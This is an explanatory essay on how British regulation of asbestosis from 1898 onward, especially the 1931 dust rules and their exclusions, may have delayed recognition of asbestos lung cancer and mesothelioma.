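# Asbestos and mesothelioma: how a known disease can hide an unforeseen one

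## Asbestos, its three main diseases and the question asked of its history

Asbestos is a group of six natural mineral fibres that manufacturers used in insulation, building boards, brake linings and many other products during the twentieth century. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and several cancers, including lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. British officials recognised asbestosis by 1930 and tried to control it by reducing dust in factories. Mesothelioma can follow much lower exposure, but researchers did not firmly link it to asbestos until 1960. Use of asbestos grew and spread in the thirty years between. This history bears on the general question of whether knowing about one harm can make another harder to see.

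### The mineral and its uses

The World Health Organization's *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases* describes asbestos fibres as strong, poor at conducting heat and resistant to chemical attack. Mills could also spin and weave them into cloth. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of a 2001 European report on late responses to hazards, starts its account in 1879, when mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. Some of these protected people. According to a 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people during the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos could have prevented 95% of those deaths. Asbestos also saved energy in boilers, and it was cheap, partly because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused.

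Three of the six fibres are the main commercial types. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the most common. The *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet*, from Australia's Asbestos Safety and Eradication Agency, describes it as the only form of asbestos in the serpentine group of minerals. Crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) belong to a different group, the amphiboles. By 1986 the WHO's cancer agency had concluded that all three cause cancer and that it knew of no safe level of exposure to any of them.

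The types differ most in how strongly they cause mesothelioma. *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026), an annual report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports a pooled analysis of studies of exposed groups. In the crocidolite studies, there were 160 excess lung cancer deaths (deaths beyond the number expected without the exposure) and 341 mesotheliomas. There were 137 and 44 in the amosite studies, and over 500 and 55 in the chrysotile studies. The ratio of excess lung cancer deaths to mesotheliomas was therefore less than 0.5 for crocidolite, about 3 for amosite and about 9 for chrysotile.

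These ratios compare two cancers with each other, so they do not rank the types of asbestos by overall danger. According to HSE, the pattern arises because a given amount of blue or brown asbestos carries a much higher risk of mesothelioma than the same amount of white, while the risk of lung cancer varies less from type to type. Britain used a great deal of blue and brown asbestos, which is a key reason for its high mesothelioma rate.

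### Three diseases side by side

The table uses HSE's figures and Gee and Greenberg's account of exposure and latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease.

| | Asbestosis | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | Lung tissue | Lung | Pleura (the thin lining around the lungs); less often the lining of the abdomen |
| Typical exposure | Heavy, usually for ten years or more | Usually ten years or more; smoking multiplies the risk | Sometimes only months, including exposure at home or near a factory |
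| Latency | Usually several decades | About 20–25 years | Typically at least 30 years, about 40 on average |
| Outcome | Irreversible and often progressive; complications can kill | Usually fatal within a few years of diagnosis | Almost always fatal, often within a year of the first symptoms |
| Deaths in Great Britain, 2024 | 503 death certificates mention it without mesothelioma | Over 2,000 (estimate) | 2,146 (provisional) |

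Asbestosis could appear sooner in the dustiest early factories. In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had fallen ill after about fourteen years of asbestos work. The patient told him that of the ten people in his workroom when he started, only he was still alive. Murray had only the man's word for this. Still, workmates and local doctors had a chance of noticing a disease that struck people in their thirties who worked in the same room.

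Lung cancer is harder to trace to asbestos because it usually looks the same whatever caused it. Smoking makes the cause harder still to identify. Gee and Greenberg cite research in which asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer fivefold and smoking alone raised it tenfold. People exposed to both had more than fifty times the normal risk, compared with about fifteen times if the two effects had simply added up. HSE has to estimate the national number of asbestos lung cancers from population studies. It puts the number roughly equal to that of mesotheliomas, but warns that the estimate is uncertain.

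Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that its death toll is a record of past exposure. People can be exposed without working with asbestos. A surgeon who died of the disease at 47 had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital in London, where he was a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973.

### Dates, bans and current deaths

The main dates, as Gee and Greenberg give them, are these:

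- **1898.** Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reports that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs.
- **1924.** An inquest in Rochdale, in northern England, considers the death of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker, and the pathologist W. E. Cooke publishes her case.
- **1930–31.** A government survey by E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price finds asbestosis in a quarter of 363 workers. Britain then issues the world's first rules on asbestos dust.
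- **1955.** The epidemiologist Richard Doll reports a lung cancer risk ten times the expected level among Rochdale workers with at least twenty years of exposure.
- **1960.** J. C. Wagner and colleagues link mesothelioma in South Africa to asbestos.
- **1965.** Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson publish a study of 76 mesothelioma cases in London, some of them in people who had only lived with an asbestos worker or near an asbestos factory.
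- **1997–2005.** France bans all asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union gives its member states until 2005 to follow.

More than 50 countries now prohibit asbestos, according to WHO's *Asbestos* (2024). The United States has moved more slowly. According to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1991. In 2024 the agency banned several remaining uses of chrysotile. Chemical companies' associations challenged the new rule as too strict, and a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. The same court dismissed all their petitions on 19 November 2026. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) held that none of the petitioners had established standing, the right to bring the case, so the rule remains in force without a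 ruling on its merits.

Deaths from mesothelioma continue long after exposure to asbestos. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 2,146 deaths in 2024, compared with 2,255 in 2023 and an average of 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020. Annual deaths in the 2010s were around ten times those in the early 1970s. HSE expects the annual total to keep falling through the 2020s and 2030s. More than 70% of those who die are now over 75, so they were young when asbestos use peaked.

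*Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 27,350 new cases of mesothelioma and 22,715 deaths from it worldwide in 2024. The WHO figure of more than 200,000 deaths a year from asbestos at work is much larger because it includes other diseases, and it is based on estimates for 2016. Mesothelioma deaths have not yet peaked in every country. China has banned only one type of asbestos, crocidolite, in 2002. *Burden of Mesothelioma in China, 1990–2023* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates that deaths there rose by 142% over that period. It attributes the increase mainly to a larger and older population, and projects that annual deaths will keep rising until 2045.

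### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Whether anyone could have guarded against mesothelioma before 1960 depends partly on what kind of knowledge they lacked. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws conclusions from the case studies in the 2001 report, distinguishes three conditions that people commonly call "uncertainty". Under risk, decision-makers know all the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they lack an adequate basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the possible outcomes.

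In 1950, a British factory inspector could treat asbestosis, at least roughly, as a risk, because Merewether and Price had measured how often it occurred after different lengths of employment. Lung cancer was an uncertainty, because doctors had reported cases among asbestos workers but nobody had yet worked out how much asbestos raised the odds. Almost nobody had considered that a few months of exposure could lead to a fatal cancer of the pleura.

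Regulators cannot use ordinary risk assessment to weigh an outcome that is missing from their list of possible outcomes. The European Environment Agency argues that they can still take some precautions, such as asking whether a substance will persist and whether its release can be reversed, because any unforeseen harm will be worse if the substance lasts. People had known for decades that asbestos dust does not break down.

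The agency also distinguishes institutional ignorance, where relevant information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people making the decision, from societal ignorance, where nobody has the information. Better communication helps with institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance calls for research and for technologies flexible enough to change when a surprise comes. The distinction is hard to apply to mesothelioma because doctors had observed scattered cases associated with asbestos during the 1940s and 1950s. The detailed history is needed to judge whether those observations amounted to knowledge that regulators lacked or were only fragments that nobody had put together.

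Neither term covers information that officials received and set aside. Gee and Greenberg point out that the reports of Deane and other women inspectors circulated widely among policy-makers and politicians, who ignored them.

The European Environment Agency suggests in *Twelve late lessons* that if a chemical has one harmful property, it may be prudent to suspect less obvious ones. This contradicts the idea that a known harm must hide others, and implies that asbestosis should have made people suspect that asbestos could cause other diseases. The agency lists asbestos among several hazards whose short-term effects were readily identified before their chronic ones, sometimes many decades before. The description fits asbestos loosely, since asbestosis is itself a slow disease. The agency adds that this pattern is not a general rule, and that the absence of early effects is no assurance that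 later ones won't appear.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

Masking occurs when a known harm makes people less likely to look for, recognise or guard against a further one. Applied to asbestos, the idea contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Asbestosis drew research away from the other diseases that asbestos causes.
2. The control of asbestosis served to justify the continued use of asbestos.
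3. The apparent success of that control created confidence that people understood the whole danger.

Evidence from the time about what people studied, decided and believed can settle these questions, but the order in which the diseases were discovered cannot. A cancer that takes about 40 years to appear might have come to light around 1960 even if asbestos had never scarred a lung.

The claim about research would be stronger if surveys recorded scarring but left out causes of death that the investigators could have collected, or if pathologists saw tumours in asbestosis patients and treated them as incidental. It would be weaker if the study of asbestosis helped to uncover the cancers, as it may have done in at least one case. In 1949 the Chief Inspector of Factories reported a high rate of lung cancer at autopsy in people with asbestosis, a pattern that doctors could see only because they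 had already diagnosed the scarring. If cancers from other slow-acting carcinogens with no earlier known disease took just as long to find, asbestosis would not be needed to explain the delay.

The claim about continued use depends on the reasons people gave and whether those reasons affected their decisions. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took "considerable trouble" over dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Similar statements from officials and manufacturers, made when they were deciding whether to restrict asbestos, would support the claim. So would exposure limits that considered only asbestosis and were then used to justify continued use. But asbestos was also defended on grounds that had nothing to do with dust control. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued that it could save more lives than it endangered and was often irreplaceable.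 If profit and usefulness would have kept asbestos on sale anyway, control of asbestosis was at most a convenient justification. Weak enforcement would suggest instead that the known disease was controlled too little, and Gee and Greenberg argue that earlier action against asbestosis would have reduced the toll of the cancers as well.

Confidence is the hardest of the three to establish, because people may not believe the reassurances they give in public. At a New York conference in 1964, J. F. Knox, the company doctor at the Turner Brothers asbestos firm, and his colleagues presented a study of lung cancer at its Rochdale factory in support of the view that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated", though they put this only as a possibility. Private letters and minutes with the same message would suggest that the people in charge believed it, while evidence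 of concealment would suggest they didn't. Turner Brothers' directors had tried to suppress Doll's lung cancer findings before he published them in 1955, and a company that hides a result is not innocently confident about it. Any confidence may also have come from the long latency alone. When dust levels keep falling, managers can always blame today's illness on past conditions, and they could do so for any slow disease, whether or not an earlier one had distracted them.

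## How asbestosis was recognised and which work the 1931 rules covered

Britain wrote its 1931 asbestos rules to prevent asbestosis, and they mainly covered the factory jobs in which inspectors had studied the disease. The rules did not address the cancers that asbestos causes, and they left many workers unprotected against asbestosis itself.

### From Lucy Deane to the inquiry of 1928

Lucy Deane based her 1898 report on what she had seen. In *Too little, too late*, the historian Bartrip (1998) quotes her superior, Adelaide Anderson, describing an asbestos works that the two women visited together. Workers there sifted, mixed and carded the fibre (carding combs it into line for spinning) with little attempt to keep the dust down and no ventilation. A medical inspector put the dust under a microscope and saw sharp, jagged particles. Deane added that where the dust hung in the air in any quantity,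 it had proved harmful, "as might have been expected".

Such reports were easy to overlook. Asbestos took up less than six lines of the chief inspector's 536-page report for 1899. Murray's patient died, and a post-mortem confirmed extensive scarring of the lungs without tuberculosis. But the government inquiry that heard Murray in 1906 did not add asbestos to its list of causes of industrial disease, and as Gee and Greenberg note, nobody checked the man's story about his nine dead workmates. The Factory Department, the part of the Home Office that ran the inspectorate, surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and inquired again in 1917, but both times it found too little evidence to act.

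Medical opinion began to change with the case of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room at Turner Brothers in Rochdale. Her doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in 1922, and she died two years later. Cooke, the pathologist, told the inquest that mineral particles from asbestos had scarred her lungs and killed her, but she had also had tuberculosis, which left some doubt about the cause. In a second paper, in 1927, Cooke named the disease pulmonary asbestosis. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer of health reported that an asbestos worker was in hospital with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis, and the Factory Department opened an inquiry the next month.

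Merewether, a medical inspector, and Price, an engineer, were assigned to investigate asbestosis. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930) gave several reasons why the disease had gone unnoticed for so long. The industry was small and fairly new, the symptoms came on slowly and could be mistaken for tuberculosis, and sick workers tended to leave.

They gave silicosis as another reason. Doctors already knew this scarring of the lungs, which dust containing free silica (as in quartz) causes in several large industries. In asbestos the silica is chemically bound to metals such as magnesium and iron, and workers in other industries with bound silica had not shown the same pattern of disease. Researchers therefore concentrated on free silica and did not fully explore what other dusts could do, so knowing about silicosis helped to hide asbestosis. Once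 doctors did turn to asbestos, it also helped them that they knew from silicosis what a dust disease of the lungs looked like.

### The survey of 363 workers

Merewether and Price estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked daily in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 374 of them. He left out people who worked in mixed dusts, which were commonly no more than a fifth asbestos, because he wanted to know first what asbestos did on its own. For the same reason, he recorded each person's work history since leaving school and excluded eleven who might have damaged their lungs in quarries, coal mines or other dusty jobs. Among the remaining 363, he found 95 with definite asbestosis and another 21 with early signs of it. X-rays of 133 workers provided a check on his chest examinations.

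| Years employed | Examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66% for the longest-serving group instead of 81%. The 1930 survey reports 66% for workers in their forties, so someone may have confused the two tables. The business historians Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, also put the rate after twenty years at four in five.

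The overall figure of 26% is higher than the rate for the industry because Merewether deliberately picked long-serving workers. He did this because there were so few of them. Among 775 people doing these jobs in several factories, 483 had been there for less than five years and only 17 for twenty or more. After correcting for this selection, he and Price put the general rate at rather less than one in eight, or rather less than one in three among people with at least five years' service.

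The survey also had an opposite bias, which led it to undercount the disease. With one exception, everybody in it was at work on the day of the examination, so it missed people who had left because they were ill. The inspectors heard of a number of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints, but did not trace them. The true toll among everyone who had ever worked in the industry must have been higher, though nobody can now say by how much. A survey of people still at work is even less likely to find a cancer that appears forty years after first exposure, often in retirement.

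Silicosis, the last dust disease that investigators had understood, also influenced which second disease Merewether and Price looked for. People with silicosis were unusually prone to tuberculosis, so they asked whether people with asbestosis were too. They found no marked susceptibility, though they warned that workers with tuberculosis would probably have left already. Tuberculosis was the only accompanying disease that had its own section in their report. Their focus on it is weak evidence that asbestosis drew research away from cancer, because hardly anyone in 1930 had a reason to suspect cancer.

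### Why less dust was a sound answer to asbestosis

The case for dust control came mostly from comparing jobs within the factories. Price and Merewether grouped workers by the job they had done longest. Spinners and people in similar jobs, such as plaiting, breathed less dust than the rest. Among workers with ten to fourteen years' service, 2 of 30 in these less dusty jobs had asbestosis, compared with 22 of 45 in the dustier ones. The rate in the dustier jobs was already high after about five years, while among spinners it did not reach that level until about the fifteenth year.

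About fifty air samples supported the ranking. Dry weaving of cloth without local ventilation was 1.95 times as dusty as spinning, and opening and shovelling the raw fibre was 2.34 times as dusty. Filling sacks by hand inside a settling chamber measured 6.84 times as dusty as spinning, which was an undercount because the particles had clumped together.

The two inspectors, Merewether and Price, reasoned that if a worker must inhale a certain amount of dust before the lungs scar badly, less dust in the air would delay the scarring. In a simple case, halving the dust might delay disablement from fifteen years to thirty. With a large enough reduction, disablement would come only after the end of an ordinary working life. They therefore expected dust control first to delay the disease and then, as methods improved, to bring about its "almost total disappearance". They thought a great reduction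 in the disease should be apparent in about ten years.

For asbestosis this was a good argument. The risk rose with years of work and with the dustiness of the job, and animals that had breathed asbestos dust also showed some scarring. The measurements were crude, and many workers had changed jobs or shared a room with a dustier process. But such errors would tend to reduce the difference between spinners and other workers, so they are unlikely to have created it.

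This argument does not apply to cancer. Asbestosis gets worse as scar tissue builds up, so a worker who inhales half as much dust can expect a milder or later illness. Mesothelioma is no milder when the exposure was slight, and a cancer that appears after retirement has not been prevented. The inspectors were writing about fibrosis, so they made no mistake here, but anyone who later took "safe from asbestosis" to mean "safe" would have been wrong. The inspectors did see a similar danger with masks, warning that respirators could give workers "a sense of false security".

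### The rules and the "dust datum"

The law allowed the Home Office to make only "reasonably practicable" rules and gave manufacturers a right to object. The Home Office customarily tried to reach agreement with manufacturers before making rules. Bartrip recounts that six inspectors met seven representatives of the asbestos firms on 8 July 1930. They gave the technical questions to a committee of two engineering inspectors and three manufacturers, which worked out ventilation for each machine.

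The committee also had to decide how much dust was too much. Its threshold, which it called the "dust datum", was the dustiness of flyer spinning, one of the two ways of spinning asbestos yarn, when done without exhaust ventilation but "under good general conditions". Only processes dustier than this needed control. Numerical limits came decades later.

An inspector could apply this sort of comparison without instruments, but it was lenient even by the standard of the 1930 survey. Merewether and Price had written that dust must come down to a level below that of spinning. Among spinners and similar workers with fifteen to nineteen years' service, 4 of 11 already had asbestosis. Nellie Kershaw had also worked in a spinning room. Flyer spinning was less dusty than ring spinning, the other method, so the committee's datum may have been somewhat lower than what those 11 workers had breathed.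 The trade unions still asked that the rules cover flyer spinning, but the Home Office refused because it thought the process safe.

The rules bore the date 31 December 1931 and took effect on 1 March 1932, with some parts deferred for up to a year. The UK Supreme Court's *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* (2014), a compensation case about exposure in the 1950s, sets out the jobs to which they applied, the scheduled processes:

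- breaking, crushing, opening, grinding, mixing and sieving asbestos;
- every stage in making asbestos textiles;
- making insulation slabs and sections;
- making or repairing insulating mattresses, which wrapped boilers and engines;
- sawing, grinding and polishing asbestos goods in a dry state during their manufacture;
- cleaning the chambers and equipment that collected dust from any of these.

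Employers had to draw off the dust with mechanical ventilation or, for some tasks, provide breathing apparatus. Some of the processes were exempt if a factory carried them out only occasionally, did no other scheduled work, and limited each person to eight hours a week on them.

Late in the drafting, officials relaxed a second safeguard because they expected the first, dust control, to work. The inspectors' draft kept young people out of certain processes. The manufacturers objected that this would interfere with training and would be unnecessary once ventilation had removed the danger. John Bridge, the senior medical inspector, thought their argument "a fair one", since the 1930 survey had found no link between age and asbestosis. The Home Office then let young people who already held such jobs keep them. This was defensible for asbestosis, but the original restriction would also have given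 some protection against a danger officials did not know about, a disease with a latency of about forty years, which young workers are the most likely to live long enough to get.

### Medical checks, compensation and prosecutions

Britain was the first country to recognise asbestosis officially as an industrial disease. A separate 1931 scheme provided yearly examinations for workers who prepared asbestos, made textiles from it or made mattresses. Medical Boards, each with two government-appointed doctors, carried out the examinations at employers' expense. If a Board suspended a worker as unfit, or certified that asbestosis had caused a death, the worker or the family could claim compensation. People who had left the industry before May 1931 received no compensation. Others had to claim within three years of leaving, although doctors already knew that the disease developed slowly.

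Tweedale and Hansen used the records of Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers, to assess the Boards' performance. From 1932 to 1940 the Boards made 10,142 routine examinations across the industry, taking an X-ray at about one in ten. They suspended 139 workers with asbestosis, including 35 who had applied to be examined. This looks very low beside the 95 cases that Merewether had found in 363 people, but part of the gap arises because the Boards examined the same people year after year and Merewether had favoured long-serving workers. The fate of the people the Boards passed is a better test. By 1948 the Boards had suspended 142 Turner & Newall workers, but at least 41 others had died of asbestosis or its complications without ever being suspended. Florence Fairbourn, a weaver, received twelve "no action" certificates between 1932 and 1945. She died in December 1946, aged 36, and the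 coroner recorded heart disease and asbestosis.

The doctors had reasons to be cautious about suspending workers. Early asbestosis was hard to diagnose, the legal test was whether it was "dangerous" for the person to continue, and suspension could leave someone without work during a depression. Some workers also chose to stay. The number of suspensions understated the extent of the disease, and death certificates understated it further. The Boards issued 15 certificates for asbestosis between 1932 and 1940, while official figures record 148 deaths from it between 1931 and 1940. Families had to apply for a certificate and pay a fee, and the Boards received only 22 applications, so refusals explain little of the difference.

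Merewether and Price had said that statistics from periodic examinations would be the only reliable test of whether the precautions worked, but the examinations missed many cases. One of Turner & Newall's chief medical officers later told Tweedale and Hansen that the yearly check-ups gave employees "a false sense of security". If so, the confidence came from poor detection of asbestosis, and would have arisen even if asbestos caused no other disease.

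Enforcement of the dust rules was light. Gee and Greenberg, citing the writer Dalton, report two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Compliance by firms is unlikely to be the only reason for so few, and inspectors in this period generally preferred persuasion to the courts. In the 1970s a local MP, Max Madden, complained that inspectors had failed to enforce the 1931 rules at Cape's Acre Mill factory in Yorkshire. The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigated and strongly criticised the inspectors.

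### Who remained outside the rules

At Turner Brothers in Rochdale, the medical scheme covered areas where about 500 people worked, half the workforce. It excluded clerical staff and people who made brake shoes or rubber-proofed goods. Within a year Merewether had investigated packers, warehousemen and storekeepers, concluded that they were also at risk and recommended that the scheme include them. Tweedale and Hansen found that the manufacturers met beforehand to arrange "an organised line of resistance", and the Home Office dropped the proposal in return for an assurance that firms would treat genuine cases generously. In 1934 the Home Secretary told Parliament that a special inquiry in 1932 into warehouses and other processes had shown no need to extend the regulations. He was referring to the dust rules and Merewether to the medical scheme, so both statements can be literally true, but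 the answer gave Parliament little reason to suspect that the government's own doctor had found a risk in those jobs.

Shipyard insulation was deliberately left out of the 1931 rules. In their 1930 report, Merewether and Price had named the insulating of boilers, pipes, engines and parts of ships as the most important work with asbestos outside manufacture. In July 1931 the unions asked for compulsory exhaust ventilation when workers refitted ships. Duncan Wilson, the deputy chief inspector who led the negotiations, rejected this as impractical and advised the Home Office that the rules were "inapplicable to work of this nature". A hood and fan were easier to fit to a stationary loom than to the work of a lagger, who might be in a different part of an engine room each day. But the 1930 report had also described precautions that did not depend on a fixed machine, such as damping the material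 and keeping other workers away during the dustiest tasks.

The medical scheme excluded laggers on land, and even the inspectorate was unsure whether the dust rules covered them. In 1949 the deputy chief inspector held that the rules applied to mixing asbestos in power stations, but not to putting lagging on or stripping it off. In a 1967 report, the inspectorate stated that they did not apply to lagging at all. Lord Kerr took a wider view in the UK Supreme Court in 2014. The case concerned Percy McDonald, who collected ash from Battersea power station in the 1950s, went into areas where laggers were working, and developed mesothelioma in 2012. Lord Kerr held that mixing asbestos powder with water to make lagging paste was "mixing" under the rules, whatever the factory's main business. He pointed out that an exemption for occasional work would make no sense if the rules covered only asbestos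 manufacturers. His reading came too late to protect the laggers, who had depended in practice on how inspectors at the time understood the rules.

The rules applied to factories and workshops, and covered dry sawing only during the manufacture of asbestos goods. They therefore did not protect carpenters who cut asbestos board on building sites, the families of asbestos workers, or people who lived near a factory. Of the 31 patients in Newhouse and Thompson's London study whose mesothelioma followed exposure at work, only 10 had held scheduled jobs.

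At a conference in New York in October 1964, the American doctor Irving Selikoff showed how badly insulation workers had fared. He had noticed that 15 of his 17 patients from one asbestos factory had asbestos diseases. The company refused him its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. Gee and Greenberg report that he examined 392 insulators with at least twenty years of exposure and found asbestosis in 339, or 86%. Their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. At the same conference, Knox and his colleagues presented their hopeful findings from the regulated areas of the Rochdale factory.

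The men Selikoff studied were Americans and had never been covered by British rules, so the study cannot show how much harm the gaps in the 1931 rules did. They had asbestosis about as often as the longest-serving British factory workers had in 1930, before there were any rules. The comparison is rough because the diagnostic methods differed, but it suggests that where nobody controlled the dust, asbestosis continued much as before, even though it was a known disease.

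That complicates the idea that asbestosis masked mesothelioma, because asbestosis was reason enough to protect laggers, and officials knew that laggers handled asbestos. The factory rules may have directed attention to the places where conditions were improving. Julian Peto, a leading researcher on asbestos cancers, later called the decision to study factories rather than users of asbestos a "stupid mistake". The choice began for a good scientific reason, as Merewether was looking for people who had breathed no dust except asbestos.

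### Whether the regulators deserve the blame

Most historians of the 1931 rules think the rules came late and favoured the manufacturers. Morris Greenberg and Nick Wikeley, a specialist in compensation law, both argued this in the early 1990s. Bartrip disagrees. He believes they judged the inspectors with hindsight, connecting scattered remarks that no reader at the time would have connected. Once Cooke and others had established that the disease existed, the government went from a first inquiry to detailed rules in under four years. Inspectors also had to deal with silicosis, dermatitis and other hazards, some of which appeared to kill more people.

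To judge whether the rules favoured the manufacturers, Bartrip relies on the opinion of Thomas Legge, a former senior medical inspector of factories who by 1931 was medical adviser to the Trades Union Congress. Legge had resigned from the inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint, so he was not inclined to accept half-measures. He praised the asbestos rules and thought they might make the disease nearly disappear. The unions lost most of their larger demands, but the manufacturers also got only small changes.

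Bartrip argues persuasively that the people involved were sincere. Their private letters match their public statements. In 1942 Merewether wrote to the chairman of Turner & Newall that they had made quicker progress against asbestosis than anyone would have expected, and that deaths after very short exposure no longer occurred. He needed the chairman's cooperation, and he added that there was "a long way to go yet", but the letter still reads as if he believed the method was working.

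His evidence that the rules succeeded is less convincing. He points out that recorded deaths from asbestosis doubled between 1931 and 1957, to 18, while imports of asbestos rose by more than 600%. But people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust of earlier decades, when imports were smaller, and those who handled the 1957 imports had yet to fall ill, so the comparison could not show how safe the later industry was. The Medical Boards' work also gives reason to doubt that all deaths from asbestosis were recorded. He has better support from doctors in the 1950s, including Richard Doll, who thought that severe asbestosis had become rarer in the factories.

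Hindsight also does not explain why some workers were left out of the rules. In 1931 Wilson turned down the unions' request about ships, and in 1932 Merewether asked for packers to be included. Documents presented by Tweedale and Hansen, who published in the same issue of *Medical History* as Bartrip and were not answering him, show that manufacturers fought to keep the scheme narrow. One Turner & Newall director wrote in December 1932 of "stretching the regulations to suit our own ends". Looking back in a book published in 1934, Legge felt that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed". Bartrip replies that anyone could say as much of a long career. That is fair to Legge, but it does not show that the opportunities weren't real.

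### Growth after 1931

Britain imported an average of 19,281 tons of asbestos a year for its own use between 1920 and 1930. On Bartrip's figures, it imported more than seven times as much in 1957 as in 1931. Countries that now belong to the European Union went on importing over 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980, according to Gee and Greenberg. The 1931 rules remained in force during most of this growth. In 1966 the Minister of Labour announced that he planned to extend them to every industry that used asbestos. *The Asbestos Regulations 1969* (HMSO, 1969) replaced them in May 1970.

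The asbestos industry was expanding before the 1931 rules. In 1930 Merewether and Price described its rapid growth and attributed it to demand from motor manufacturers, electrical firms and builders, and to the wish to save fuel. Asbestos had a similar history in France, Germany, Italy and the United States, which also suggests that British regulation was not the reason it stayed on sale.

The rules also did little to slow the industry. Up to 1948, Turner & Newall paid £15,690 for medical examinations and £57,476 in compensation, together about half of one per cent of its after-tax profits of over £14 million. Ventilation was an additional cost, but a firm could treat asbestosis as a minor expense.

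There is better evidence that the rules made continued use easier to accept. Merewether wrote in 1934 that the manufacturers' progress against dust "relieves the apprehension" that goes with a serious occupational disease. The same year, the Home Secretary told Parliament that his department had learned of about 60 deaths from asbestosis, all due to exposure before the rules. He was very probably right, since the rules were less than three years old, but his answer gave members little reason to ask for more.

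Legge thought it vital to control asbestos dust because he held that no type of asbestos was comparatively harmless and that no other material could replace it. He had wanted a ban on lead paint, which had substitutes. So the critic best placed to object accepted that industry should go on using asbestos because it was useful, and dust control made that decision tolerable. The rules helped to legitimise asbestos in this limited sense. To show that they did more, one would need evidence that somebody in authority was ready to restrict asbestos but held back because asbestosis seemed to be under control. The negotiations of 1930 and 1931 contain no sign of such a person.

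## Lung cancer treated as a complication of asbestosis

The doctors who first connected asbestos with lung cancer found the cancer in people who already had asbestosis, and many of them concluded that the scarring had caused it. If they were right, preventing asbestosis would also prevent the cancer. Factories would need no separate exposure limit for cancer, and researchers would have no reason to look for lung cancer in asbestos workers whose lungs were unscarred. Most specialists now think that asbestos can cause lung cancer without asbestosis, but some still disagree.

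### The scarring theory

The 2015 Korean paper *Review of carcinogenicity of asbestos and proposal of approval standards* describes the theory that asbestos causes asbestosis, which in turn causes cancer. On this view, asbestos cannot cause lung cancer without first causing asbestosis. In the 1930s, the German researcher Nordmann suggested that the tumours grew from the cells lining the smallest airways and air sacs, which multiply abnormally in late asbestosis, as they do in other diseases that scar the lungs.

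The idea fitted what doctors knew about cancers caused by work. *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (Doll, 1975) notes that soot, tar and X-rays had all produced skin cancers in badly damaged tissue, which made the cause hard to deny. Doctors were much slower to accept that a specific agent could cause cancer inside the body. Lung disease killed about half the miners at Schneeberg in Saxony and Jachymov in Bohemia. Two doctors recognised it as cancer in 1879, but experts commonly blamed silicosis in an inbred population with a hereditary weakness. In 1921 Margarethe Uhlig, from Schneeberg, suggested that radiation was responsible. Others resisted this until after 1945, by which time many more miners had breathed radon, a radioactive gas, in the uranium mines of Colorado.

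British researchers reached a similar conclusion about mustard gas in 1955. They found 29 lung cancer deaths among men with pensions for gas poisoning, against 14.0 expected. But pensioners with bronchitis who had never been exposed to the gas had almost the same excess, 29 against 14.4. Since nearly all the gassed men had bronchitis too, the researchers thought bronchitis probably explained both results. In 1962 a Japanese team reported on 485 men who had manufactured the gas and breathed it for much longer. Thirty-three of them had died of respiratory cancers, against 0.9 expected.

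In both cases doctors saw the cancer but attributed it to a lung disease they already knew. Asbestosis usually takes heavy exposure, so if asbestos caused lung cancer only through asbestosis, air with too little dust to scar the lungs would also have too little to cause cancer. And if an asbestos worker developed lung cancer without scarring, doctors would count it as unrelated to asbestos.

### From one weaver to compensation in Germany

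Lynch and Smith, in South Carolina, described a 57-year-old man in *Pulmonary Asbestosis III* (1935) who had woven cotton for about 22 years and asbestos for about 21. At the autopsy they took the diseased area at the base of his right lung for tuberculosis, but under the microscope it proved to be a cancer that had started in a bronchus, one of the large airways. They knew of no earlier report of lung cancer in an asbestos worker, though few people with asbestosis had been autopsied.

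Lynch and Smith wrote that the cancer "certainly did not antedate fibrosis of the lung" and that chronic irritation of the bronchi might explain it. One case could not show whether the two diseases were connected. Even if the fibrosis came first, it did not necessarily cause the cancer, because heavy dust could have scarred the lung and later caused the cancer separately. The report attracted little attention, according to Doll, although lung cancer was still uncommon in the United States.

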